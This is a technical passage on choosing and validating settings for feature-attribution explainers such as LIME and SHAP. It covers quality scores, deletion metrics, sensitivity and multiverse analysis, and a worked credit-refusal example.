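6. If the line fits badly, plot the output against each feature. The analyst can then fit a curve, explain a smaller change and label it as such, or report that no single slope describes the model at this distance. Changing the width only to raise R² would answer a different question.

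When the inputs have no natural distance, as with abstract measurements, the analyst can set a minimum R² and a maximum error in advance, then start with a narrow kernel and widen it until the fit fails either condition. The analyst has to repeat this search for each input, because a model can be nearly straight around one input and sharply curved around another. The explanation should state the resulting width.

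## Choosing settings by quality scores

A team can choose measurable properties that a good explanation should have, score each configuration on them, and let a program search for the configuration with the best total. OptiLIME did this for LIME's kernel width with a single measure of fit. Other programs search over several settings at once, and over explainers too. The team no longer has to judge each setting separately, but it still has to choose the scores, how the program computes them, and how much weight each one gets.

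### Two programs that search for settings

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, introduced an early program of this kind, AutoXAI. The user picks the properties and gives each one a weight. The program tries a configuration, scores it, and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide what to try next. The total for a configuration $h$ is

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q(h)$$

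where $c$ is the number of properties, $w_q$ is the weight of property $q$, and $s_q$ is the score for that property after rescaling.

In Cugny and colleagues' main example, a physician wants to understand a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes. The three properties were robustness (how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly), fidelity (measured with the infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues) and brevity (how few features the explanation contains), with weights of 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively. They list three LIME configurations from the resulting ranking. The last two columns below show the totals recalculated with less weight on brevity.

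| Features in the explanation | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity weight 0.25 | Brevity weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.023 | 0.910 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 1.019 | 0.957 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.939 |

Each weight ranks a different explanation first. The physician's lack of time is a good reason to value brevity, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.25. Because the rescaling uses earlier results, a total also depends partly on what else the program has tried. Cugny and colleagues sensibly let the physician look at explanations of several lengths before choosing one.

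The search also chose the number of altered copies, which was 3,656 for the one-feature explanation. This is an odd setting to choose by total score, because the total excludes computing time and more copies bring LIME closer to its target. A smaller number probably scores best only because of random variation.

Cugny and colleagues measured gains only in computing time. Scoring LIME's robustness took 488 seconds without shortcuts and 1.2 seconds when the program stopped early and reused earlier results, with little change in the score. This speedup makes a search practical, but it is not evidence that the search finds better explanations.

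Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, tried to provide such evidence. Their program inspects a neural network, lists the explainers that work with it, and runs a grid search over each explainer's settings. By default it maximises ABPC, a score that compares the effect on the network's output of removing the highest-ranked parts of the input first with the effect of removing the lowest-ranked parts first.

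Kim and colleagues applied the program to a network that detects tumours in liver scans. They compared the heatmaps from before and after the search with outlines drawn by medical experts, which the search had not used. For most explainers, a larger share of the attribution fell inside the outlines after the search. LIME and KernelSHAP improved most, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the program divides the image into segments.

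This is better evidence than a higher ABPC would be, because the outlines are independent of the score. But the outlines covered the healthy liver as well as the tumour, because the network might recognise either, so a heatmap that highlighted the whole organ would match them well. The outlines also only show where the liver is, and the network may be using other parts of the image.

### How a deletion score works

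ABPC belongs to a family of fidelity scores that delete parts of the input. A typical deletion score works as follows.

1. Rank the features by attribution and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace the values in the highest-ranked group and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until no original values remain.
4. Combine the recorded outputs into one number, often the area under the curve that they form.

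If the explanation put the most influential features first, the output falls early and the area is small.

The replacement values in step 2 are also a baseline that the team has to choose, like the explainer's. The refused loan applicant, for example, had ratings of 3 for income, 5 for debt and 4 for credit history, and a score of −5. With the average applicant as the baseline, the explanation ranked history first, then debt, then income. With applicants who barely passed as the baseline, it ranked debt first, then income, then history. Replacing this applicant's ratings raises the score, so a good ranking makes the score rise early.

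If the program replaces ratings with those of the average applicant, the history-first order raises the score from −5 to 0, then 3, then 5, an average of 2.67 after the three replacements. The debt-first order raises it to −2, then 0, then 5, an average of 1. If the program instead uses the ratings of applicants who barely passed, the debt-first order has the higher average.

| Explanation | Replacing with average ratings | Replacing with ratings just above the cut-off |
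|---|---|---|
| Compared with the average applicant | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Compared with applicants just above the cut-off | 1.00 | 3.33 |

A team that used this score to search for the best baseline would get back the baseline it had put into the score. Mismatched explanations, though correct for their own baselines, also score worse than putting the features in random order, which gives 1.67 on average.

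*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes three more settings, one of which is the size of the groups. In the credit example, replacing all three ratings at once gives every explanation a score of 5, so the score can't be used to compare them. With images, very small groups require many model evaluations, and changing only a few pixels can make the network produce odd outputs.

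Another setting is the rule for combining the outputs. The area depends only on the order of the features, so an explanation that orders them correctly can get a perfect score even if the sizes of its attributions are badly wrong. Some researchers instead use a correlation between outputs and attributions, which takes size into account. The remaining setting is whether to rescale the attributions beforehand, since explainers return numbers in very different ranges.

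The later steps of the calculation are also a problem because, once most of an image is noise, it looks like nothing in the training data, and the output may provide little information about the original prediction. Stopping as soon as the predicted class changes would avoid some of this, but Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that it adds another setting.

### Changing the winner by changing the score

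Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how much these choices can matter by comparing three explainers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The explainers were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers; Saliency, which uses the plain gradient; and KernelSHAP. Lower scores are better.

| Explainer | Replacing pixels with uniform noise | Blurring pixels |
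|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency ranks best and LRP worst when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks best when the replacement is blurring. Researchers commonly use both kinds of replacement, so a reader who saw only one column of the table would have no reason to doubt it.

They then searched for settings that favoured a chosen explainer, using three group sizes, three kinds of replacement, and attributions with or without rescaling. All 18 combinations were ordinary choices from the literature. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they found settings for each of the three explainers that ranked it first. LRP ranked first with a score of 43.53, about twice as bad as its original 21.31, because the same settings worsened the other explainers' scores even more.

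The search had less effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Saliency kept first place in all three attempts, although its lead over the runner-up fell from 3.79 to 0.45 in one of them. The experiment shows that somebody could manipulate a published comparison without using an unusual setting, though not that anybody has. The same method would work for choosing among configurations of one explainer.

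As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every combination of the score's settings and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the set of combinations, $M$ is the number of explainers, and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of explainer $m$ under combination $a$, counting from 0 for the lowest score. Across the four datasets in the study, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. A team could rank configurations the same way.

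With three explainers, ranks assigned at random would average 0.33, so LRP's lead is small. The ranks of KernelSHAP and Saliency changed greatly with the settings, with standard deviations of about 0.3. On ImageNet, Saliency had the best score under the original settings but the worst average rank, which a team running only the original comparison would not have seen.

Averaging makes it harder to pick one convenient combination, but someone still has to decide which ones to include. Two of the three replacements in the study were kinds of noise, so noise counted twice as much as blurring. The ranks also depend on which other explainers are compared, and the computation grows quickly as the team adds settings.

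Wickstrøm and colleagues thought that scores based on human annotations would be harder to manipulate because they have at most one setting. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, found more choices. An annotation of a tumour can be its full region, its outline, a box around it or a point at its centre. The score can measure overlap, distance or whether the strongest attribution falls inside the annotation. It can use the attributions as they are, or first apply a threshold that keeps only the strongest.

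Karagoz and colleagues tested four explainers on two synthetic datasets and two medical ones. For each explainer, they ranked the four kinds of annotation by how well the heatmaps matched them. Applying a threshold changed which annotation matched best for one of the four explainers on brain scans and three of the four on chest scans. Distance-based scores were the most sensitive to the threshold, while the position of the strongest attribution hardly depended on it.

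The study compares annotation types and doesn't show the ranking of explainers changing, so it complements the MNIST result rather than replicating it. But it weakens the idea that using annotations makes a score independent of settings.

### When the explainer and the score use the same method

An explainer can get a high score because the score repeats the explainer's own calculation. Feature Ablation, for example, replaces one feature at a time and reports how much the output changes. Faithfulness Estimate, a fidelity score, also replaces features and checks whether the changes in output correlate with the attributions. If both replace single features with the same values, the correlation is perfect by construction.

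*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. The study compared Feature Ablation, KernelSHAP and LIME on 32 datasets, dividing the cases into 20 groups by the models' accuracy and by whether all the models had been right or wrong. Across the groups, the average Faithfulness Estimate ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for Feature Ablation, from 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and from −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

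The lead disappeared on Selectivity, a deletion score that replaces features cumulatively. In one typical group, Feature Ablation scored 0.517, LIME 0.523 and KernelSHAP 0.527. Pereira and colleagues suggest that similar perturbations explain the high Faithfulness Estimates, but they did not test this by changing the perturbations. Selectivity may also be too coarse to separate the three explainers.

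A small model shows that the suggestion is at least plausible. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + x_3$$

at the input (1, 1, 0.6), with zero as the replacement for every feature. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone lowers the output by 1, and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 0.6, so Feature Ablation returns (1, 1, 0.6). SHAP splits the product between its two factors and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.6).

| Explainer | Correlation with single removals | Average output during cumulative deletion |
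|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 1 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | −1 | 0.33 |

SHAP gets the worst possible correlation but does better than Feature Ablation on cumulative deletion, where lower is better. Both sets of attributions are exact, but Feature Ablation describes what happens when one feature is removed, while SHAP divides the total output among the features. When the team chooses a score, it is therefore also choosing which of these two kinds of explanation it will get.

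Rawal and colleagues make a more general argument about the many fidelity scores that measure how well the attributions predict the model's output at artificial points around the input. For any such score, one could define an explainer that returns the attributions with the smallest error. With squared error and normally distributed points, that explainer is a version of LIME. It approaches the gradient as the points move closer to the input, and choosing the points another way gives SHAP. Comparing explainers on such a score therefore partly measures how closely each one resembles the explainer that minimizes the error.

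Pereira and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations changed least when the input changed slightly. Its average sensitivity was between 0.12 and 0.45, compared with 0.89 to 1.46 for KernelSHAP. A weighted total could rank LIME first or last of the three, depending on the weight the team gave to robustness.

### AXE, a score that avoids artificial inputs

Rawal and colleagues designed a score called AXE to avoid these problems. They start from three principles. A score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs, or for different models, and it should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data.

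AXE tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decision.

1. For each input, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the $k$ rows in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the input from its decisions for those rows.
4. Count how often the prediction is right across the dataset.

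Suppose a model approves everyone whose first feature is positive and ignores the second. Rows that match an applicant on the first feature get the same decision as the applicant, so an explanation that ranks that feature first scores about 1. An explanation that ranks the second feature first scores about 0.5, because rows that match only on that feature have mixed decisions.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminate by race or sex but respond to artificial inputs in a way that makes LIME or SHAP attribute their predictions to a harmless feature. In all ten tests, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named a harmless one. Two scores based on artificial changes failed in three and seven of the ten tests. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) repeats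 the claim of a 100% success rate, but it comes from the same group and is not an independent test.

The result convincingly demonstrates the danger of artificial inputs. It is weaker evidence that AXE can choose settings, because the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with a single most important feature, whereas two configurations of SHAP usually differ in less obvious ways.

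AXE has settings too, but they cause less trouble than those of deletion scores. The user can avoid choosing $n$ by combining the results for all possible values. In the researchers' comparisons, the scores broadly agreed when $k$ was 1, 3, 5 or 9. The user must also choose a dataset and a way to scale the features, since scaling affects which rows count as similar.

The larger difficulty is that AXE gives high scores to explanations whose features help to predict the model's decision, even if the model did not use them. In the earlier example, the model returns the first of two features that always have the same value. An explanation that names the unused second feature gets a perfect AXE score, because rows that match on one feature also match on the other. A lender that must give only the reasons its system used could not rely on that score.

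AXE also ignores the signs of the attributions, so its score would be the same whether an explanation showed debt helping or hurting a refused applicant. It can't settle the choice of baseline either. A higher score for an explanation that ranks debt first would mean that debt predicts the lender's decisions well among similar applicants, not that the applicant wants a comparison with people who barely passed. Requiring only realistic data is also a choice about which question to answer, and an engineer who wants to know how a network handles a broken sensor would reject that requirement.

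### Different models need different sample counts

A team that has found good settings for one model may want to reuse them for the next version. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested whether precision settings carry over between models. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a dataset of news texts. Within a dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

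They then increased the number of samples or integration steps until each network's explanations stopped becoming much more stable. With SmoothGrad, some networks needed up to three times as many samples as others for the same dataset. With Integrated Gradients, all the networks for a given tabular dataset needed the same number of steps, but those for the news texts needed anywhere from 25 to 300.

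Default values can be far too low. Captum, a widely used software library, draws 25 samples for KernelSHAP unless the user asks for more. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, 25 samples are too few for the regression to have a unique solution, and attributions from repeated runs differed by an average distance of about 83,000, even though the networks' outputs are probabilities. With 50 samples, the average distance was 0.45.

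Müller and colleagues conclude that users should tune explainers for each model individually. Their experiment supports this for sample counts and step counts, the only settings they varied. They used a zero baseline throughout, so the results don't support choosing a new baseline for each model. A team comparing two models would normally keep the baseline fixed, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a change in attributions came from the model or the baseline. The study's stopping rule is also based on whether stability is still improving, but a user needs to know whether the remaining error could change a conclusion.

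### Usefulness as a rival standard

A team can measure whether an explanation helps people do their work better, rather than score a property of the explanation. This ties the choice of settings directly to a purpose and doesn't require deciding how to replace a missing feature. Researchers do this fairly rarely. In the review of new explainers that Rawal and colleagues cite, about one in seven papers included a user study.

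*How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém et al., 2021) reports an early experiment with professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, with the data and the model's score, and with the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third explainer. They were more accurate with explanations than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Without the data-only condition, the explanations would have looked more useful than they were.

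*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value and found that none reliably improved accuracy, so a team tuning for accuracy would have had no clear winner. If the team had tuned for confidence instead, it might have picked conditional replacement, and its analysts would have felt surer of decisions that were no better.

Experiments of this kind also require too much data for fine-tuning an explainer's settings. To detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 82% with 80% probability, a team needs about 6,000 independent decisions for each configuration. The 2026 experiment recorded fewer than that across all its versions. A user study can compare two or three very different designs, such as two comparison groups, but not twenty kernel widths.

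An explanation can also be useful without being accurate about the model. It may help a fraud analyst by drawing attention to a suspicious address that the model ignored, but an auditor who relied on it would reach a false conclusion about the model. The test therefore has to use the task for which people will read the explanation.

### When a score can rule a configuration out, and when it can select one

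A quality score can rule out a configuration if it tests for something that any good answer to the stated question must have. KernelSHAP with 25 samples for 30 features fails such a test because its reruns disagree far too much to support any conclusion. LIME fails one if its linear fit predicts the model's output no better than a constant at the distance from the input that matters to the reader.

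A low deletion score means very little unless the replacement values match the explanation's own reference, as the credit example shows. If they match and the explanation scores no better than a random order of the features, the team has good reason to reject the explanation or look for a fault in the code. The team should also test the score on random attributions. Rawal and colleagues found that the two scores based on artificial changes rated a random explainer surprisingly well, and a score that does this can't rule out many bad explanations.

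A team can use a quality score to choose a configuration when all the candidates estimate the same quantity and differ only in precision or compute. For example, a team that has already fixed SHAP's background population can compare sampling methods by how much their results vary between reruns, then choose the sufficiently precise method that uses the least compute. It should still check that each method converges to the right quantity.

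A score can also be used to choose among settings that define the question if it measures exactly what the reader needs from the explanation. Suppose an engineer needs to predict how a model will respond to sensor errors of a known size. The infidelity score for errors of that size measures how well an explanation predicts those responses, so it is reasonable to choose the amount of smoothing that minimises it. The same score would not help a loan applicant who wants to know how they differ from people who were approved.

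The team should choose the configuration on one set of inputs and report its score on another. If 18 configurations are equally good and their scores contain independent random error, the highest score will be about 1.8 standard errors above the average by luck. The team should also look at individual explanations, because an average score can hide large changes in them.

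## Testing whether a conclusion survives other reasonable settings

After an analyst has stated a purpose and run a few quality checks, several configurations often remain defensible. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst runs all or a sample of them and records which statements about the decision hold under each.

### One refusal under three baselines

Suppose the lender in the credit example adds a third baseline for the refused applicant, whose ratings were (3, 5, 4). The new baseline is the average borrower who repaid a loan in full, with ratings of (6, 3, 8). It suits an applicant who asks how they differ from the lender's successful customers. The baseline scores 11, so the attributions add up to −16.

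| Baseline | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 4, 9) | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Applicants just above the cut-off (4.5, 3, 5) | −3 | −6 | −1 |
| Borrowers who repaid in full (6, 3, 8) | −6 | −6 | −4 |

Some statements about the refusal hold under every baseline, and others depend on which one the lender uses.

| Statement | Baselines that support it |
|---|---|
| Debt counted against the applicant | All three |
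| Debt was among the two largest factors | All three |
| Debt mattered at least as much as income | All three |
| Debt mattered more than income | Average applicant, just above the cut-off |
| Income was among the two largest factors | Just above the cut-off, repaid in full |
| History was the main reason | Average applicant |

A letter that says "the main reason was your credit history" leaves out that this result came from one comparison. The lender could instead write, "Your debt counted against you. It was one of the two largest factors whether we compared you with the average applicant, with people who barely passed, or with borrowers who repaid in full." If the letter also calls credit history the largest factor, it should name the comparison, as in "Compared with the average applicant, your credit history was the largest factor."

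For a linear score, the analyst can also calculate the baseline value at which a statement stops being true. Debt counts against this applicant under any baseline with a debt rating below 5, so a reader who prefers a fourth group as the baseline can check the statement without running the explainer again.

### Designing the analysis

1. Write the statement so that a configuration can support or contradict it. It might concern the sign of an attribution, a place in the top three or the order of two features. "Debt was important" is too vague. Decide in advance how to count ties.
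2. List the settings that could affect the statement and the defensible values of each, with a reason for every value. "It is the software's default" is not a reason. Record the list before looking at the explanations.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as conditional replacement with a single baseline row, which carries no information about how the features depend on each other.
4. Draw enough samples in each configuration to keep random error from deciding the result.
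5. Run every remaining combination, or a sample if there are too many.
6. Report how many configurations supported the statement, how many contradicted it and how many left it unresolved, and name the ones that did not support it.

The number of configurations grows quickly as settings are added, from 81 for four settings with three values each to 729 for six. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) tests ways of sampling from such a set. Its round-robin method goes through every value of every setting in turn and randomly picks a configuration that uses that value and has not yet run, so even a small sample includes each value. On average, about 20% of the configurations were enough to estimate accurately how strongly each setting affected the results.

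That figure does not apply to a claim that a statement holds in every configuration. If 5 of 200 configurations contradict the statement, a random sample of 40 will miss all five about a third of the time. When the sample contains no contradictions, the analyst should therefore write "in all 40 configurations we sampled" rather than "in all configurations". Round-robin sampling can draw some values too often when the analyst has removed invalid combinations, so a plain random sample is safer for estimating the share of configurations that support a statement.

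### Separating rerun noise from a change of question

Suppose the lender tests the statement "debt mattered more than history" by running SHAP with each of the three groups as background data, using both independent and conditional replacement for absent features. The table shows the size of debt's attribution minus the size of history's. The independent replacement values are exact because the score is linear. The conditional replacement values are invented averages of five reruns, each with a standard error of 0.5.

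| Background | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Just above the cut-off | +5.0 | +3.2 |
| Repaid in full | +2.0 | +1.8 |

Four configurations support the statement and one contradicts it. The sixth, at +0.6, is less than two standard errors from zero, so the analyst should call it unresolved. About three times as many draws could settle it if the gap stays the same.

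Pooling the runs would be a mistake. If debt came out ahead in four of the five reruns of the unresolved configuration, and independent replacement also ran five times, the statement would hold in 24 of 30 runs. But that 80% would combine sampling error with a real difference between comparison groups, and more computation can remove only the sampling error.

Explanations can vary so much between reruns that comparing settings is pointless. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, explained a network that detects tumours in tissue images. They ran LIME three times with different seeds and compared the rankings of the image segments, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.015 with ordinary segments and 0.18 with segments that followed the outlines of cell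 nuclei. The runs agreed more about the most influential segment, scoring 0.38 with ordinary segments and 0.62 with nuclei segments on a different scale. An analyst who changed the kernel width in this setup and got a new ranking could not attribute the change to the width, because a new seed would have changed the ranking too.

Once the noise is small, the analyst can ask which setting causes the remaining disagreement. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) compares configurations that differ in only one choice, measures the spread within each set, and then summarises the spreads. In the table, switching the replacement method while keeping the background fixed changes the gap by 2.6, 1.8 and 0.2, an average of 1.5. Switching the background while keeping the replacement method fixed gives ranges of 7.0 and 2.6, an average of 4.8. The choice of background therefore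 matters more here.

A common alternative is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the settings. With these numbers, the estimated effect of conditional replacement would be only +0.2, because the increase of 2.6 for one background nearly cancels the decreases for the others. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such regressions often fit the results poorly. Their method can also report the largest spread instead of the average, which is useful when a setting is harmless in most configurations but reverses the conclusion in a few.

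### What SAM found

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe *SAM* as the first systematic study of how explanations respond to the explainer's settings. They used 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers all labelled correctly. Two classifiers were ordinary networks, and two were robust versions, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. For each photograph, they made a reference heatmap, changed one setting and compared the new heatmap with the reference.

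| Explainer | Setting | Reference | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | Size of the noise | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Sliding Patch | Patch width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Optimisation steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |

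Sliding Patch covers one part of the image at a time with a square and records how the prediction changes. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the classifier's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues measured the similarity between heatmaps in three ways. Rank correlation checks whether the pixels keep their order, the structural similarity index compares local patterns, and a correlation of edge directions compares shapes. The measures disagreed when LIME's seed changed. The edges still matched closely, but the other two measures fell well below 1. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because LIME colours whole segments, so the segment outlines appear in every heatmap regardless of the attributions. An analyst should therefore choose a similarity measure that responds to the statement being tested.

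Many heatmaps changed considerably, and so did their scores on three measures of accuracy. One measured how well the heatmap located the main object. For the ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of a single photograph's score across settings was about half the average score. Even a one-pixel change in the patch width, which left the heatmaps almost identical, shifted the location scores by about 10% of their average.

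The average scores over the whole dataset did not reflect this sensitivity. If one photograph's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the seed changes and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average stays at 0.7, but anyone relying on either explanation would notice the difference. Some settings did affect the averages. Changing LIME's number of segments varied the average of one accuracy score about 130 times as much as changing its seed did.

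Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tried three realistic combinations of settings for each of three explainers, including Integrated Gradients, on the same kind of photographs. The quality scores did not change significantly in most of their tests. That is reassuring for someone comparing explainers across a dataset, but it doesn't show whether an individual explanation would change, which is what a refused applicant or a patient needs to know.

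How much the results vary with the explainer's settings also depends on the model. Accuracy scores for explanations of the robust classifiers varied 2.4 times less on average than those for the ordinary ones. But when Bansal and colleagues changed LIME's seed or made large changes to the patch width, the robust classifiers' heatmaps were not consistently more stable, perhaps because robust training covers small changes to pixels and not the removal of whole regions.

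Bansal and colleagues treat high sensitivity as a reason to doubt an explanation's correctness. That is right for a random seed, but patch width determines how much of the image is removed at once, so changing it changes what the explanation measures. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want from explanations, likewise says that explanations should ideally be insensitive to settings, including the baseline. But in the credit example, an explainer that gave the same attributions under all three baselines would be wrong about at least two of them.

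### Regions where explanations converge

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, includes sensitivity to settings as one of 41 groups of measures. It describes a more constructive use of this sensitivity: *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) searched for a region of settings in which the explanations converge. In such a search, an analyst moves a setting through a range, compares the explanations from neighbouring settings, and looks for a stretch where they barely change.

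For a sample count, such a plateau is evidence of precision. For a setting that defines the question, it shows only that the exact value within the stretch makes little difference. The function $f(t) = t - 1.5\sin t$ from the discussion of kernel widths has two plateaus. At $t = 0$, with normally weighted copies and a kernel width of $s$, the fitted slope is

$$1 - 1.5\,e^{-s^2/2}$$

| Width | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
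|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.47 | +0.09 | +0.98 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

An analyst who searched between 3 and 5 would find almost perfect agreement on a slope of +1, while one who searched between 0.05 and 0.2 would find nearly as much agreement on a slope of about −0.5. Someone who wants to know the effect of a change of 0.2 needs the negative slope.

A plateau can also come from an explainer that has stopped working. *s-LIME* (Gaudel and colleagues, 2022), a different paper from Zhou and colleagues' *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. The ridge penalty can cause this when the copies' weights are small, as *GLIME* also notes, so a search limited to very narrow widths could converge perfectly on an explanation whose coefficients are all zero.

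A plateau is useful after the purpose has narrowed the range of settings. If the applicant can change their debt by between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations and the slope barely changes across the matching widths, the choice among those widths matters little.

### Multiverse analysis and the dispute over its summaries

Statisticians face a similar problem when they can defend several ways of cleaning and modelling the same data. In one study that Rewolinski and colleagues cite, analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times, and only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result.

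Multiverse analysis tests a hypothesis with every justifiable combination of choices. Each combination is called a specification. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from smallest to largest and shows the choices that produced each one underneath. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications to test the claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, and found that support for the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

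Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a collection of results. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish between interpreting the estimates by themselves and interpreting each one together with its specification. According to a review they cite, about a quarter of multiverse analyses take the first approach. Their main example is a 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted the statistically significant results and concluded that political science findings lack robustness. Auspurg objected that many specifications were poorly justified and that some violated regression assumptions. When she removed most of the unjustified ones, the estimates became more stable. In their reply, Ganslmeier and Vlandas put more weight on identifying which choices matter.

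In 2026, Modrák used the phrase "manufacturing of doubt" for analyses that play down the specifications. A smooth curve of results looks like a probability distribution, although the most common estimate is no more likely to be correct than any other. Linde and colleagues propose replacing the curve with a decision tree, pruned to the choices that change the result most. For the six SHAP configurations above, the first branch would separate the average-applicant background from the other two.

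The case for reporting specifications is even stronger for explanations. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) requires all specifications to estimate a common or comparable quantity. Otherwise, differences in their results may reflect differences in what they estimate. Rerunning SHAP with different seeds meets this condition but changing the baseline does not, so the spread across baselines is not uncertainty about one correct attribution. An analyst can still test whether "debt counted against the applicant" holds for each baseline, but should report the results as separate findings.

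Averaging the attributions over the three credit baselines hides that separation. The averages are about −3.7 for income, −5 for debt and −3.3 for history. Because the score is linear, these are exactly the attributions for a single baseline of about (4.8, 3.3, 7.3), which blends average applicants, people who barely passed and borrowers who repaid. No reader asked for a comparison with that blend. Averaging is appropriate for reruns of one configuration, or when the blend is a population someone cares about.

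### Whether the list decides the result

Reporting the share of reasonable settings under which a conclusion holds replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because someone has to decide which settings are reasonable. For example, "History was the main reason" holds under one of the three baselines. If the lender added the average applicant from last year and from the past five years, and both had nearly the same ratings as the current average, the statement would hold under three of five. The share would rise from 33% to 60% without any change in the model or the applicant.

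Duplicate baselines are less likely to affect a statement that must hold under every baseline, but a baseline drawn from a new group of applicants can still overturn it. Suppose the average refused applicant has a debt rating of 6. Against that baseline, this applicant's debt gets an attribution of +3. The comparison helps an analyst who wants to know why this case scored differently from other refusals, but it doesn't help an applicant who asks what kept them from getting a loan. The list should include only baselines that answer the reader's question or a close variant of it.

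An analyst can also make a conclusion look robust by leaving out a baseline that contradicts it, or fragile by adding poor baselines. If the analyst lists each configuration and the reason for including it, readers can exclude the ones they reject and count again, which they can't do with a percentage alone.

### Agreement from a shared error

Configurations that produce the same conclusion may share a fault. If a data error doubled this applicant's debt rating, the explanations from all three baselines would still show debt counting against the applicant. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the model is linear, but also that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. Several runs that share such a setting could all miss the same feature.

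Bansal and colleagues showed a classifier a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on an empty background and explained the prediction with Sliding Patch. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank heatmaps, because hiding such a small piece of the ball hardly changed the prediction. All three settings would support the conclusion that no part of the image mattered.

Processing heatmaps can also make models that work differently appear to agree. As Bansal and colleagues averaged over a larger number of noisy copies, an ordinary network's heatmaps became up to 1.4 times more similar to a robust network's unsmoothed heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation, another way of cleaning up gradients, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Someone who saw only the cleaned heatmaps could overestimate how similar the two networks are.

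More configurations of the same kind won't reveal a fault they all share, but two other checks might.

- Test the statement on the model directly. In the credit example, lowering the debt rating by 1 raises the score by 3, which confirms without any explainer that debt works against applicants. For the tennis ball, covering the whole ball would expose the blank heatmaps as misleading.
- Repeat the analysis on a model that has learned nothing. Graziani and colleagues compared their explanations with those of a network with random weights, whose attributions were almost zero. If a statement also holds for an untrained network, the agreement probably comes from the explainer or the image.

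Neither check covers every fault. Changing one feature at a time, for example, can miss an interaction between two features.

### When no statement survives

If the configurations don't agree, the analyst should first check how many are unresolved, since more samples may settle them. If the disagreement remains, a weaker statement may still hold. In the credit example, "history was the main reason" fails under two of the three baselines, but "history counted against the applicant" holds under all three. The analyst should report that the stronger statement failed and not present the weaker one as the original aim.

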